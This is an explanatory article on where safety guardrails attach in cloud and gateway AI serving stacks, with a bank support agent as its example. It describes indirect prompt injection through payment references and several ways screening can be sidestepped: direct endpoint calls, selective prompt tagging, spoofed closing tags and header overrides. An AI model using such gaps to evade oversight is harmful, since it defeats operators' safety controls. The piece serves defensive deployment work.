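# Safety screening of AI services in cloud and edge deployments: where guardrails sit in the serving stack

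## How a hosted AI service answers a request, and what a guardrail does

A guardrail is a check on a generative AI system that works separately from the model's own training. It can block, alter, reroute or flag a request, an answer or an action without changing the underlying model. DigitalHub's *AI Service Guardrails*, a guide for people who deploy AI services, includes leaving the model unchanged in its definition of a guardrail. Some guardrails are lists of forbidden words. Others are classifiers, programs that score text for violence or personal data, for example. Others are guard models, language models that judge whether content breaks a policy.

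In a hosted service, the model runs on a provider's machines, and a request passes through several layers of software before reaching the model. These layers and the hardware beneath them make up the serving stack. Where a guardrail sits in the stack determines how much information it has and what it can still prevent.

### One request through the stack

A bank might rent a language model from a cloud provider to run a support assistant. A customer types in the bank's app, "I sent £400 to the wrong account yesterday. Can you cancel the transfer?"

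The app handles the message first. It tracks who has logged in and the conversation so far. It adds a system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions to the model. It may also search the bank's help pages and paste in the passage on cancelling payments. This assistant is an agent, meaning it can also take actions, so the app includes a list of tools, which are functions the app may run at the model's request. One tool looks up pending transfers and another cancels them.

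The whole bundle then goes to a gateway, a server that carries all traffic between the bank's applications and the models. (A small firm may do without one.) The gateway forwards the bundle to the cloud platform's model endpoint, the address at which the provider accepts requests. The endpoint checks the bank's credentials, applies rate limits and passes the request to the engine, the program that runs the model.

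The engine processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic estimates that a token in its Claude models is roughly 3.5 English characters, so the customer's 72-character message is about 21 tokens, probably a small part of the bundle. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a working draft of standard definitions, divides the engine's work into two phases. In prefill, the engine processes all the input tokens in parallel, which takes time roughly proportional to the length of the input, excluding anything the engine has cached. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time.

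The model first produces a tool call, a structured request to look up the customer's pending transfers. The app runs the lookup, adds the result to the bundle and calls the model again. On the second pass the model proposes a cancellation, and on the third it writes a reply. Answering the customer's one question therefore takes three passes through the gateway, the endpoint and the engine.

The reply travels back through the same layers. The service usually streams it, sending it piece by piece while the model is still writing. The wait before the first piece arrives is called the time to first token. At 50 milliseconds per token, a pace Gaikwad uses as an illustration, text appears at about 900 words a minute, and a 200-token reply takes about ten seconds to finish. Streaming lets the customer start reading near the beginning of those ten seconds instead of looking at an empty screen until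 the end.

Guardrails that screen input add to the time to first token, and those that screen output add to the total time. According to Microsoft's figures from April 2026, its cloud guardrails add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they run. The bank's request could involve six such checks (the message, two tool calls, two tool results and the reply), which would add 0.3 to 0.6 seconds if they run in sequence. Five of the six come before the final reply begins. Published speed figures may omit this delay. Gaikwad distinguishes measurements of the engine alone, which exclude safety filtering, from measurements of the service that users call, and warns against comparing the two without adjustment.

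### Where a check can attach

| Attachment point | What the check reads | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| User input | The customer's message, sometimes with the earlier conversation | The question about the £400 |
| Retrieved documents | Passages from a search, before they join the prompt | The help page on cancelling payments |
| Internal activations | The numbers that the engine computes as it processes tokens | Out of the bank's reach, since the provider runs the engine |
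| Tool call | The function that the model wants to run, and its arguments | "Cancel transfer 8841" |
| Tool result | The data that comes back, before the model reads it | Amounts, payees and payment references |
| Answer | The text on its way to the customer | "I have cancelled your transfer" |
| Physical action | A command to a robot's motors | None; in a warehouse, the speed of an arm |

Vendors divide this sequence differently. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, an open specification in public preview, lists eight points: agent start-up, input, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, final output, and shutdown. Microsoft's overview of its cloud guardrails lists four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, written for its NeMo Guardrails library, has separate stages for retrieved documents and for steering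 the conversation. None of these lists includes checks on internal activations, which have to run where the engine runs, or on motor commands, which have to run close to the machine.

Retrieved documents and tool results need their own checks because strangers can write in them. For example, someone sending the customer money could put instructions to the model in the payment reference, an attack called indirect prompt injection. A check on the customer's message does not examine that text. When Microsoft's tool-response check detects such an attack, the agent stops immediately and does not save the malicious content.

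A check may also cover less than its name suggests. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final output, according to the company's *Guardrails and human review* (as of November 2026). If the bank's front-desk agent hands the customer over to a payments agent, the input check does not run again. Microsoft's setting for tool checks has no effect on tools that do not support them. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, noted in July 2026 that its guardrails do not check the model's reasoning text.

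### Trained refusals, system prompts and abuse monitoring

Suppose the customer instead asks for help forging a payslip for a loan application. A guardrail might stop this, but other mechanisms also affect whether the service helps.

The model itself may decline a request in ordinary text because its developer trained it to, and the bank cannot adjust that behaviour the way it can adjust a filter. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, the response carries the machine-readable stop reason "refusal" when a separate classifier stops a streamed answer, but the developer receives a normal text response when the model itself declines. A bank that counts only stop reasons will undercount refusals.

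The system prompt may also forbid help with fraud. Microsoft wrote in June 2026 that such instructions are useful but "aren't enforceable", because they share one stream of text with user input, retrieved content, tool results and anything an attacker has inserted. The model has to weigh the bank's instructions against the rest of that text, but a rule in code outside the model does not depend on the result. A guard model has less of this advantage, because it also reads the attacker's text and can in principle be manipulated by it.

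Abuse monitoring tracks an account's behaviour over time. According to Microsoft's July 2025 documentation, its algorithms assess how often harmful content appears in a customer's traffic, how severe it is, and whether the pattern looks deliberate, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. An AI model may then review samples, and authorised employees may check them if the automated review is inconclusive. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before any suspension. The monitoring uses the same kind of classifier results as a guardrail, but it happens far too late to stop the payslip. The customer here is the bank, because it holds the cloud account, so one persistent fraudster using the bank's app could count against the bank.

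### What a guardrail can do

The guardrail allows most traffic. When a prompt fails the check in Amazon Bedrock, the service returns a message the bank wrote in advance instead of an answer and discards the model call (AWS, *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*).

A guardrail can mask personal details instead of blocking the whole text, replacing a name or an email address with a tag such as {NAME}. This suits a call centre that wants summaries of its conversations without the callers' personal details.

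Rerouting sends the request to a different model, which is called fallback, or to a person. In October 2025, Anthropic suggested a manual version of fallback to developers who met frequent refusals on two of its models, saying they could try an older one with different restrictions. OpenAI illustrates rerouting to a person with a support agent that has a tool for cancelling orders. The run pauses before the tool executes, the application can store the paused state, and the same run resumes once someone approves or rejects the action. The bank could require this review for any transfer above a certain sum.

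Flagging lets the content pass with a note attached. Microsoft calls this "annotate" and offers it for models but not for agents, where a detection always blocks the content.

A guardrail can also break. Microsoft's specification treats any runtime error as a denial, which is called failing closed. A guardrail that fails open lets the traffic through when an error occurs.

### How guardrails go wrong

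AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* also uses the example of a bank that wants its assistant to avoid investment advice, which is "harmful" here only in the sense that it is against the bank's policy. The guardrail uses a short definition of the topic and up to five sample phrases, such as "Should I invest in gold?"

Suppose a guardrail is meant to block requests for investment advice. If it blocks a customer who asks which of their accounts pays the most interest, the error is a false positive. A false negative occurs when it lets through a request it should have blocked, such as "My brother put his savings into gold, would you?"

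The threshold is the score above which a classifier's output counts as a violation. If the interest question scores 0.62 and the gold question 0.55, a threshold of 0.5 blocks both and a threshold of 0.7 lets both through. A threshold of 0.6 wrongly blocks the interest question and wrongly lets the gold question through. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

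AWS and Microsoft use "high" in opposite ways for these settings. In AWS's content filters, HIGH strength catches the most content because it blocks even what the classifier flags with low confidence. Microsoft's High threshold catches the least, since it flags only the most severe content. Microsoft's documentation nonetheless labels High "most restrictive", which looks like a mistake given its own description of the setting.

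The flag rate is the share of all traffic on which the guardrail acts, rightly or wrongly. Suppose 50 of 10,000 daily messages ask for investment advice. The guardrail catches 45 of them and also flags 1% of the harmless messages, or about 100. The flag rate is then about 1.5%, and roughly two thirds of the flags are wrong. The bank can read the flag rate from its logs, but the error rates are harder to measure. Gaikwad points out that measuring false refusals requires a set of requests already labelled as benign.

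Shadow mode, in which the guardrail runs on real traffic and records its decisions without acting on them, can reveal such problems before customers encounter them. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes such a setting, called detect mode, and gives an example record in which violence was detected at low confidence and no action was taken. The bank could run its investment filter this way for two weeks, find the interest questions among the flags, and rewrite the definition. Staff would also have to read a sample of what the filter did not flag to find the false negatives.

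### Early checks and late checks

The later a check runs, the more context it can use and the less time it has to prevent harm. A check on the customer's message about the £400 will find nothing, because the message is harmless. The danger is that the model picks the wrong transfer and cancels the rent payment. A check on the tool call can compare the amount with the sum the customer named. A check on the answer can use the whole exchange, but by then the rent payment has been cancelled, and withholding the answer does not restore it. If the service streams its answer, the customer may already have read part of the sentence announcing the cancellation.

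Late checks also waste more money. AWS charges only for the guardrail's evaluation when the guardrail blocks a prompt. If the guardrail blocks an answer instead, the customer pays for evaluating both the prompt and the answer, and for the model's work generating the answer.

Developers can reduce the trade-off by choosing between a blocking check, which must finish before the next step begins, and a parallel check, which runs while the model works. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, runs input checks in parallel with the model request and cancels the request if the check fails. Its checks before a tool call always block, so a call that fails the check never executes. OpenAI recommends blocking checks where starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks where speed matters more than avoiding some wasted work.

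A guardrail placed late in the serving stack has context about a request only if the system passes that context to it. Microsoft observes that classifiers often receive isolated text, without information about which tool is about to run or what the agent has read. Its example is a credential for the workplace chat service Slack, which is safe to use for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has opened a confidential document. The credential is the same in both cases, so a check that examines only the current call cannot distinguish them.

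For an agent that takes actions, the best compromise is to check each action just before the tool call, when much of the context has accumulated but the action has not yet happened. OpenAI accordingly tells developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect. This check does not catch harmful text that a model writes without calling any tool, such as the steps for forging a payslip, and the last place to stop that text is in the answer.

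## Who runs the guardrail: the application, a gateway or the cloud platform

The bank probably uses language models for more than its support assistant. Suppose the fraud desk uses one to summarise customers' reports, the wealth desk uses one to draft investment notes, and an analyst has written a script that calls a model directly. The bank has to decide whether each team screens its own traffic or one group screens everything. In practice, that means choosing whether the guardrail software runs in each application, in a gateway that the applications share, or in the cloud platform that hosts the models.

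### A library inside the application

The application's developers can import a guardrail library, such as NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, or call a screening service from their own code. They set the policy, and their check can use any data the application holds, including who has logged in, the whole conversation and the tool about to run.

The weakness is that the check covers only the code that calls it. The analyst's script does not import the library, so its requests reach the model unscreened. Requests from a new feature of the support assistant also go unscreened if its author forgets to add the check.

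Acting on the result is also the developers' job. When an application calls Model Armor, Google's screening service, directly through its REST API, the service only detects violations and the application has to block them, according to Google Cloud's *Overview* of the service's integrations. If the check fails, the team that wrote the application is usually responsible, since it chose the check, connected it and decided what happens on an error.

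### A gateway shared by many applications

When guardrails run in a gateway, the gateway's operator, usually a central platform team, controls the policy, and one setting can cover every application behind the gateway. Cloudflare added guardrails to its AI Gateway in February 2025. Operators choose hazard categories, whether to flag or block each one, and whether to screen prompts, responses or both (Cloudflare's *Introducing Guardrails in AI Gateway*).

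Some gateways use a cloud provider's classifiers. Agentgateway's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* describes a proxy that applies AWS's filters to models on any cloud or on the customer's own machines. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* describes a plugin that does something similar with Google's filters.

Databricks, a data platform company, uses a guard model instead. According to its *Configure guardrails for Unity AI Gateway endpoints* (May 2026, when the feature was in beta), the gateway sends the text to a second model, the evaluator, with a prompt describing the policy. Operators can attach up to three blocking checks and one rewriting check to the input, and the same number to the output. The blocking checks run in parallel, and the rewriting check, which might mask an email address, runs only if they all pass. The evaluator returns a verdict and a confidence score, but the gateway blocks the text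 whenever the evaluator flags it, however low the confidence, so operators have no threshold to adjust. To change the balance between false alarms and missed violations, they have to rewrite the prompt or change the evaluator.

A gateway covers many applications but may examine little of each conversation. Databricks passes the evaluator only the latest user message or the model's answer, without the system prompt, earlier turns, tool calls or images. Kong's plugin also checks only the last message by default, and Kong warns that combining several messages reduces accuracy. If a customer asks about two funds and then types, "So which would you pick?", a check for investment advice would receive only that question. Databricks acknowledges that its design cannot detect an attack that escalates over several messages.

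The gateway also screens only the traffic that passes through it. If the analyst has a key to the model provider's endpoint, the script can call the endpoint directly. To prevent this, the bank has to keep the provider's keys inside the gateway and stop other machines from reaching the endpoint.

The platform team is responsible for configuring the gateway, but the team also depends on the vendor's code. Before version 3.14, Kong's plugin silently ignored any Model Armor result whose filter type it did not recognise. A bank could have switched on a new Google filter, seen it in the console and received no protection from it at the gateway. The plugin now blocks requests when it does not recognise the filter type in the result.

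### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

A check in the cloud platform runs next to the model endpoint, so it can cover every call to that platform, including the analyst's. Whether it does depends on the provider's defaults and the customer's settings.

On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for hosted models, a guardrail is a named bundle of policies. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six kinds:

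- Content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and prompt attacks, each with its own strength.
- Denied topics cover subjects such as investment advice.
- Word filters match exact words and phrases.
- Sensitive information filters block or mask personal details.
- Contextual grounding checks compare an answer with the retrieved source and with the user's question.
- Automated Reasoning checks test an answer against a set of logical rules.

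A call to a model then proceeds in four steps, as AWS describes them:

1. Bedrock evaluates the input against all the configured policies in parallel, so the delay depends on the slowest policy and not on the sum of them.
2. If any policy blocks the input, Bedrock returns the prepared message and stops there.
3. If the input passes, Bedrock evaluates the model's response against the policies configured for output.
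4. Bedrock then returns the response unchanged, masks parts of it, or replaces it with the prepared message.

Customers can freeze a guardrail's configuration as a numbered version, but not the classifiers behind it, which AWS updates automatically. The same version of the bank's guardrail might therefore block a message this week that it passed last week, and AWS advises customers to keep testing.

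For a model hosted elsewhere, an application can use AWS's standalone ApplyGuardrail call. The application sends the text, specifies the guardrail and marks the text as input or output. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), the text is a question about how to invest for a retirement income of $5,000 a month. Without running a model, the service returns a notice that the guardrail intervened, the denied topic "Fiduciary Advice" and a refusal message. To protect a model on another cloud, the application has to make one call before the model runs and another afterward, and act on both results. In effect, the check is part of the application but uses the platform's classifiers, so a developer can forget to include it, as with any other application check.

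The same is true of Bedrock's own models if the bank relies on developers to name a guardrail in each request. AWS has offered two remedies. Since March 2025, an administrator has been able to write an access rule that rejects any call without the required guardrail (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI* (2025)). Since April 2026, the head office of an organisation with many AWS accounts has been able to apply a guardrail to all of their Bedrock calls without any action by developers (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026)).

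Developers can tag parts of a prompt to mark what a guardrail should screen. An application that pastes search results into its prompt, for example, might use tags to screen only the customer's words. But a developer could also get around an enforced guardrail by tagging one harmless sentence and leaving the rest unscreened. AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), written while the feature was in preview, tells administrators to set tags to "ignore" to prevent this. The tutorial's sample policy sets them to "honor", however, so an administrator who copies it would still allow the workaround. Under the syntax in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock policies*, the guardrail evaluates everything by default.

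### Microsoft's default content filters

Microsoft applies a filter to its hosted models by default. As of December 2025, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the filter graded text in four categories (violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm) at four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high). It blocked text graded medium or high in both prompts and the model's answers. In Microsoft's examples, a claim that physical punishment does children no harm is low-severity violence, which passes by default, and a plan to threaten a hospital with explosives is high severity.

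Customers can set the levels separately for prompts and completions. The fraud desk could block only high-severity violence in prompts, but everything from low severity upwards in completions. People who report threats have to quote them, while the model does not need to write any.

Any customer can change these thresholds, but customers need Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off or have them only annotate content without blocking it. As of December 2025, only "managed customers" could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. A small firm with an unusual but legitimate need, such as reviewing transcripts of violent footage for a court, would have had to work within the thresholds or use another service.

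By default, the check for direct jailbreak attempts was on but the check for indirect prompt injection was off, so a bank worried about instructions hidden in payment references would have had to turn the second check on. The filters do not apply to audio models such as Whisper.

Developers can override the filter on a deployment, which is one installed copy of a model with its own settings. One way is to name a different filter configuration in a request header, which replaces the deployment's configuration for that call. Even if the deployment's own configuration is strict, callers can therefore reduce filtering to the level of the loosest configuration they can name.

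In Microsoft's agent service, an agent's guardrail fully replaces that of its underlying model, and an agent without its own guardrail inherits the model's. In one Microsoft example, the model's guardrail flags only the most severe violence, while the agent's flags violence of low severity and above in the user's message and the final answer. Tool calls and tool results are not scanned for violence, because the agent's guardrail has no violence check for them. These agent guardrails cover only agents built in Microsoft's service, not others that the customer has registered in Microsoft's control panel.

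### Google's Model Armor

Model Armor stores its filter settings in templates. Each template sets which filters run and the confidence level at which each one reports a violation. The filters cover hate speech, harassment, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, prompt injection and jailbreaks, malicious links, and sensitive data. A request to Google's Gemini models can specify one template for the prompt and another for the response.

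Each template has an enforcement type. "Inspect only" amounts to shadow mode, while "inspect and block" stops any text that violates the template.

Floor settings are meant to provide a minimum. According to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*, they stop anyone from creating or updating a template that is less strict than the floor. They can also screen Gemini calls in a project, a unit of cloud resources that usually belongs to one team or application. Google's standard command for turning on this screening sets it to "inspect only" unless the administrator changes it, so a new floor may not block any Gemini calls.

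Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains which safety settings apply when a developer calls Gemini through the platform, formerly Vertex AI. If the request names a Model Armor template, the template overrides the floor settings. If it doesn't, the floor settings apply alongside any Gemini safety filters the developer has configured, and the stricter result takes effect. A request that names a template and also configures Gemini's filters produces an error. If none of these is in place, only the model's own behaviour protects the user.

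A named template should not be able to set weaker screening than the floor, because Google rejects templates that are too lax. However, a lax template may be older than the floor. In that case, Google raises a finding for the security team, according to an earlier version (May 2026) of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. Requests that name the old template would apparently still override the floor until someone fixes the template. The floor also does not check a template's sensitive-data settings.

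The integration with the developer platform has larger gaps, which remained in November 2026. It covers only Gemini models called through the generateContent method without streaming, and it screens text but not documents or images. It would not screen the bank assistant's answers if they were streamed, or a PDF uploaded by a customer. Google tells developers to send documents to Model Armor's REST API instead, which accepts text, documents and images but leaves blocking to the application. For other companies' models, Google offers Model Armor through its gateway products, but those integrations also screen only text.

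If Model Armor is not available in the region that handles a request, the request continues unscreened. If Model Armor is available there but the named template is not, the request fails.

### When head office and a project disagree

Suppose the bank's head office wants to block threatening language wherever a classifier detects it with at least medium confidence. The fraud desk wants to block it only at high confidence, because its customers report threats. If a customer writes, "He says he'll break my legs if I don't pay him by Friday," and the classifier flags the message with medium confidence, whether it is blocked depends on the cloud provider.

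| Platform | How the two settings combine | The customer's message |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Both guardrails run, and the stricter control wins | Blocked |
| Google | The project's floor overrides head office's | Let through |
| Microsoft (grading severity instead of confidence) | The deployment's own filter applies, and a later scan reports the violation | Let through, at least until someone changes the filter |

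On AWS, guardrails set by the organisation, the account and the individual request all apply at once. The fraud desk can add restrictions but cannot remove any, so it has to ask head office for an exemption. Head office could leave the desk's account out of the policy or exclude a model from it, but excluding a model would also exempt every other application that uses that model in the accounts under the policy.

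Google does the opposite and lets lower-level settings override higher-level ones. Floor settings can apply to the whole organisation, a folder of projects or one project. Each project can inherit the floor, replace it with custom settings or disable it, so the "floor" is a default that a project can go below. Changing floor settings requires a particular administrative permission, so head office can enforce a minimum only if it keeps that permission away from the project teams.

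In an example from Google Cloud, a folder requires a filter for malicious links and a project inside it requires detection of prompt injection. Google gives the project's settings precedence, even though the two requirements do not contradict each other, and says that custom settings override any inherited ones. The malicious-link requirement therefore seems to lapse in that project. An administrator who wants both should write both into the project's floor.

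Microsoft lets administrators set minimum controls for a subscription or a resource group within it, with exceptions for particular deployments. In the process Microsoft describes, a scan marks the fraud desk's deployment as "Violations detected", and someone then opens its settings and corrects them. Microsoft does not describe the policy blocking the deployment's traffic in the meantime. Without a block, the fraud desk has time to argue for an exception, but a misconfigured deployment also keeps running until somebody looks at the scan results.

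Layers from different vendors can also conflict. Kong advises customers who use its Model Armor plugin to disable Google's floor settings, because the floor fails in some modes, such as streaming, and blocks Kong's analytics. This advice is reasonable for traffic that goes through Kong, but the floor was also the check that could catch a direct call to Gemini. Before disabling it, a bank should make sure that nobody can bypass the gateway.

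### Who is responsible when the check fails

A missed threat or a wrongly blocked customer can result from the classifier the provider built, the threshold head office may have chosen, or the fraud desk's decision about how to use the model. Microsoft gives its customers final responsibility for ensuring that their applications comply with its code of conduct. AWS advises customers to keep testing after its automatic updates, so they too have to find out whether a change to the classifier broke anything.

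This division is clearest when a guardrail fails. Databricks' gateway fails closed, so traffic stops if an evaluator breaks. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, for another gateway, lets the operator choose between failing open and failing closed. Google's platform integration fails open when Model Armor is unreachable or has an internal error. As of November 2025, Microsoft's filter also failed open. If it was down or too slow, the request completed without filtering, and the response included an error note that the application could check for.

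An organisation that configures a platform guardrail correctly can therefore still serve unscreened answers during an outage. That may be acceptable for a shopping assistant, but the bank should probably have its application check for the error and withhold any unscreened answer.

Usage limits can also be a problem. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 calls a minute per project, which covers 600 exchanges because checking a prompt and its response takes two calls. A bank might exceed that if its app fails on payday, when customers most need the assistant.

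### Central rules and rules that fit the purpose

The main argument for central enforcement is coverage, since the controls also reach applications the security team does not know about, such as the analyst's script. This is probably a greater benefit than the one AWS emphasises, which is that the team can set controls once instead of configuring every account. Central rules also limit the damage when a developer loosens a filter to stop complaints about false positives.

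A guardrail applied uniformly can still miss harmful content. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful text and images, so even at best about one harmful item in eight gets through. The announcement gives no matching false positive rate, and the 88% is hard to interpret without one because a filter that blocked everything would score 100%.

Central control also means that one mistake can affect many accounts. A malformed guardrail identifier in an AWS organisation policy makes every Bedrock call fail across the accounts it covers. Including an Automated Reasoning check in an enforced guardrail also causes failures, because enforcement does not support it. Guardrails do not support embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search, so applying one to such a model causes failures unless the administrator excludes the model. AWS recommends attaching a new policy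 to a few accounts first.

Checks tailored to an application's purpose are useful because content is often unwanted only in a particular setting. Databricks offers a sample prompt for a product's support assistant that flags a request for a lasagna recipe and passes a question about how to get started with the product. Rules this specific may not suit a whole company. A rule against investment advice, for example, suits the bank's support assistant but would make the wealth desk's assistant useless. Databricks publishes no error rates for its sample prompt, so the example doesn't show how well such checks work.

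A gateway can run a purpose-built check for each application by giving each one a separate endpoint with its own prompt. The support assistant's rule about investment advice can run there, and developers cannot forget to call it as long as the gateway is the only route to the model. However, the gateway check does not see the earlier conversation, so it may let the model answer a customer who asks "So which would you pick?" The check belongs in the application when its decision depends on that history or on which transfer the model is about to cancel.

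How strict the central rules should be depends on how the platform combines them with each team's settings. On AWS, teams can only add restrictions, so head office should make each filter no stricter than is workable for the application that legitimately needs the loosest setting. For threats, that application is the fraud desk, and the support assistant can add a stricter filter of its own. On Google Cloud, head office could start with the stricter setting and let the fraud desk relax it, provided head office trusts whoever has permission to make that change.

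## Screening the request within a time budget

A check on the customer's message can delay the answer, so its speed matters almost as much as its accuracy. Matching the message against a word list takes perhaps a millisecond but doesn't account for context. A guard model can check a whole sentence against a written policy, but the bank then has to run a second language model on every message.

### From word lists to guard models

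The fastest check compares the text with a list of words, or with patterns for data in a fixed format, such as a card number's sixteen digits in groups of four. Writer, which sells a platform for AI agents, has a built-in check for personal, financial and health identifiers that customers can place ahead of the others. If it blocks a message, the later checks don't run, which saves their cost and keeps the identifiers away from any outside company that runs those checks.

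Keyword lists work poorly when a phrase's meaning depends on context. A list containing "break my legs" would flag both a customer who makes that threat and one who reports it to the fraud desk. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, gathered public safety datasets and found that many labels came from keyword tagging. They had a large language model relabel 48,218 text samples in context and audited some of its decisions by hand. The model changed about 21% of the labels, and 97% of those changes were from violation to harmless. The model also makes mistakes, so 21% isn't an exact error rate for keyword tagging, but the pattern of changes suggests that keywords mostly flag too much.

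Small classifiers are slower than word lists but generalise better. One design turns the message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with the embeddings of stored examples. If the nearest examples are requests for investment advice, the check classifies the new message as one too. Avinash and colleagues use a heavier design, a compact language model with four small, separately trained add-ons, one each for toxicity, sexism, privacy and prompt injection.

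A classifier with fixed categories is of little use for a policy outside them. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested existing guardrails on violations of policies drawn from the EU's AI Act, using the F1 score. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of violations caught, and runs from 0 to 1. Microsoft's Azure Content Safety averaged 0.002 and AWS's Bedrock guardrail 0.283. Neither product's standard categories cover the AI Act, so these scores are weak evidence of how well they catch violence or hate. Granite Guardian, a guard model with 3 billion parameters, averaged 0.679, but a filter can get a high F1 score even if it flags too much. If half the items in a test set are violations, a filter that flags everything scores 0.667.

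### Shieldstral: a policy as a yes-or-no question

Some guard models take the policy as input along with the text, instead of relying on fixed categories. The French company Mistral released one, Shieldstral, in August 2026. It has 3 billion parameters and fits on a single 16-gigabyte graphics processor (GPU), according to Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026). Anyone can download the weights, but Mistral doesn't host the model, so the bank would have to run it on its own machines.

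Each request to Shieldstral contains a fixed system message and three fields. "Instruct" sets the context and strictness, "Query" contains the policy as a yes-or-no question, and "Document" holds the text or image to judge. The bank could write "You are reviewing content for a regulated financial platform" in "Instruct" and "Does this content provide specific financial investment advice?" in "Query". Both come from an example in Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral*, where an assistant's answer telling someone to put all their savings into Bitcoin scores 0.972.

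The score comes from a single output token. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score before choosing the next one. Shieldstral's software keeps only the raw scores for "yes" and "no" and converts them into a number between 0 and 1, as Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The value of s depends only on the gap between the two raw scores. It is 0.5 when they are equal and about 0.88 when "yes" leads by 2. The default threshold of 0.5 therefore flags the text whenever the model gives "yes" a higher probability than "no".

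Most of Mistral's examples score close to 0 or 1. When asked whether a message promotes physical violence, the model gives 0.003 to a question about exercises for core strength and 0.986 to "How can I hurt someone without being caught?" The threshold matters for scores in between. On a hypothetical educational site for children, a request for a scary story about monsters that eat people scores 0.531, so a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 flags it, but 0.7 does not.

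An operator with several policies can check a message against each one in a separate call or against all of them in a single call. Mistral gives the example of an insult followed by a promise that the reader will "get what's coming". In separate calls, the message scores 0.998 for harassment, 0.798 for threats and 0.007 for hate speech. One broad question about whether the content is unsafe would take a single call, but it wouldn't show which policy the message broke. The fraud desk needs that detail because it wants to treat threats and insults differently. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's documentation page for the model, recommends one question per call unless the operator only needs an overall verdict.

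Calvi and colleagues trained the model on the same text with different questions so that it would answer the question asked instead of flagging anything unpleasant. A passage about setting a house on fire might appear once with a question about violence, answered "yes", and again with a question about a neighbouring category, answered "no". Their test of unfamiliar policies is similar. When the question is about deliberate physical harm, the correct answer is "yes" for a beating and "no" for a kidnapping.

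Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3% on that test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, with 20 billion parameters, scored 94.1%, but it writes out a long chain of reasoning before its verdict. The two tied at 84.9% on ordinary text benchmarks. When customers have to wait for an input check, avoiding the reasoning seems to justify a score three points lower. Shieldstral is a weaker choice for a bank whose customers write in many languages, because it scored 70.3% on prompts in RTP-LX, a benchmark covering 28 languages, while OpenAI's model scored 83.9%. Mistral also warns that encoded text and very long documents make Shieldstral less reliable.

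Even a one-token verdict takes time, because the model must first process the whole input. *Shieldstral-1.0-3B*, an independent developer's conversion for Apple computers, takes about 124 milliseconds per verdict on an M4 Max chip in the version built for 256 tokens and about 233 milliseconds in the version built for 512. A data-centre GPU would probably be faster, but longer text would still take longer.

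### Which text to screen

The customer's message is only a small part of the input that reaches the model. Screening the whole input takes longer and costs more if the service charges by length. It also produces false alarms, because the system prompt, like a prompt attack, tells the model how to behave and what to ignore. AWS notes this similarity and tells developers to tag the user's words so that its attack filter can tell the two apart.

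By default, TrueFoundry removes the system prompt before sending text to almost any guardrail, while agentgateway includes it. A bank that moved an attack filter from TrueFoundry to agentgateway could see harmless requests blocked because of instructions in its own system prompt.

AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* suggests that developers may also leave out search results from trusted sources and earlier messages that the guardrail has already checked. Leaving out the bank's own help pages is reasonable, but the bank should tag payment references along with the customer's words, because strangers can write them. Skipping earlier messages brings back the problem of "So which would you pick?", which looks harmless without them. TrueFoundry checks all messages by default but lets callers check only the last one for speed.

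If the bank used the same tag in every request, a customer who learned it could type the closing tag and add an attack after it, where the guardrail doesn't screen the text. To prevent this, AWS recommends adding a new random suffix to the tag for each request.

### Adding up the milliseconds

Suppose the bank runs four input checks. Pattern matching masks card numbers in 2 milliseconds, a small classifier checks for prompt attacks in 25 milliseconds, a guard model checks for requests for investment advice in 60 milliseconds, and an outside moderation service returns a result in 110 milliseconds, including the network trip. The main model takes 400 milliseconds to produce its first token. These figures are illustrative.

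Masking has to come first because it changes the text that every later step uses. The other three checks only return a verdict, so the bank can choose when to run them.

| Arrangement | First token of a harmless answer | Block, if the guard model flags the message | Model time wasted on a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| One after another, then the model | 2 + 25 + 60 + 110 + 400 = 597 ms | 87 ms | None |
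| All three together, then the model | 2 + 110 + 400 = 512 ms | 62 ms | None |
| All three alongside the model | 2 + 400 = 402 ms | 62 ms | 60 ms |

When blocking checks run in series, their delays add up. Checks that run in parallel take as long as the slowest one, so making the 25-millisecond classifier faster would not reduce the delay in the second arrangement. In the third, the checks add delay only if one of them takes longer than the model's first 400 milliseconds. If the outside service took 900 milliseconds, the customer would wait 902 milliseconds, because the system must hold the answer until the verdict arrives.

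TrueFoundry's gateway works roughly like the third row, cancelling the model's request when a parallel check fails. Checks that rewrite the prompt run first, in order of priority. Writer's similar "during-call" mode holds the answer until both the model and the check have finished. OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library (as of November 2025) places masking in a "preflight" stage before the model call and jailbreak detection in parallel with the call.

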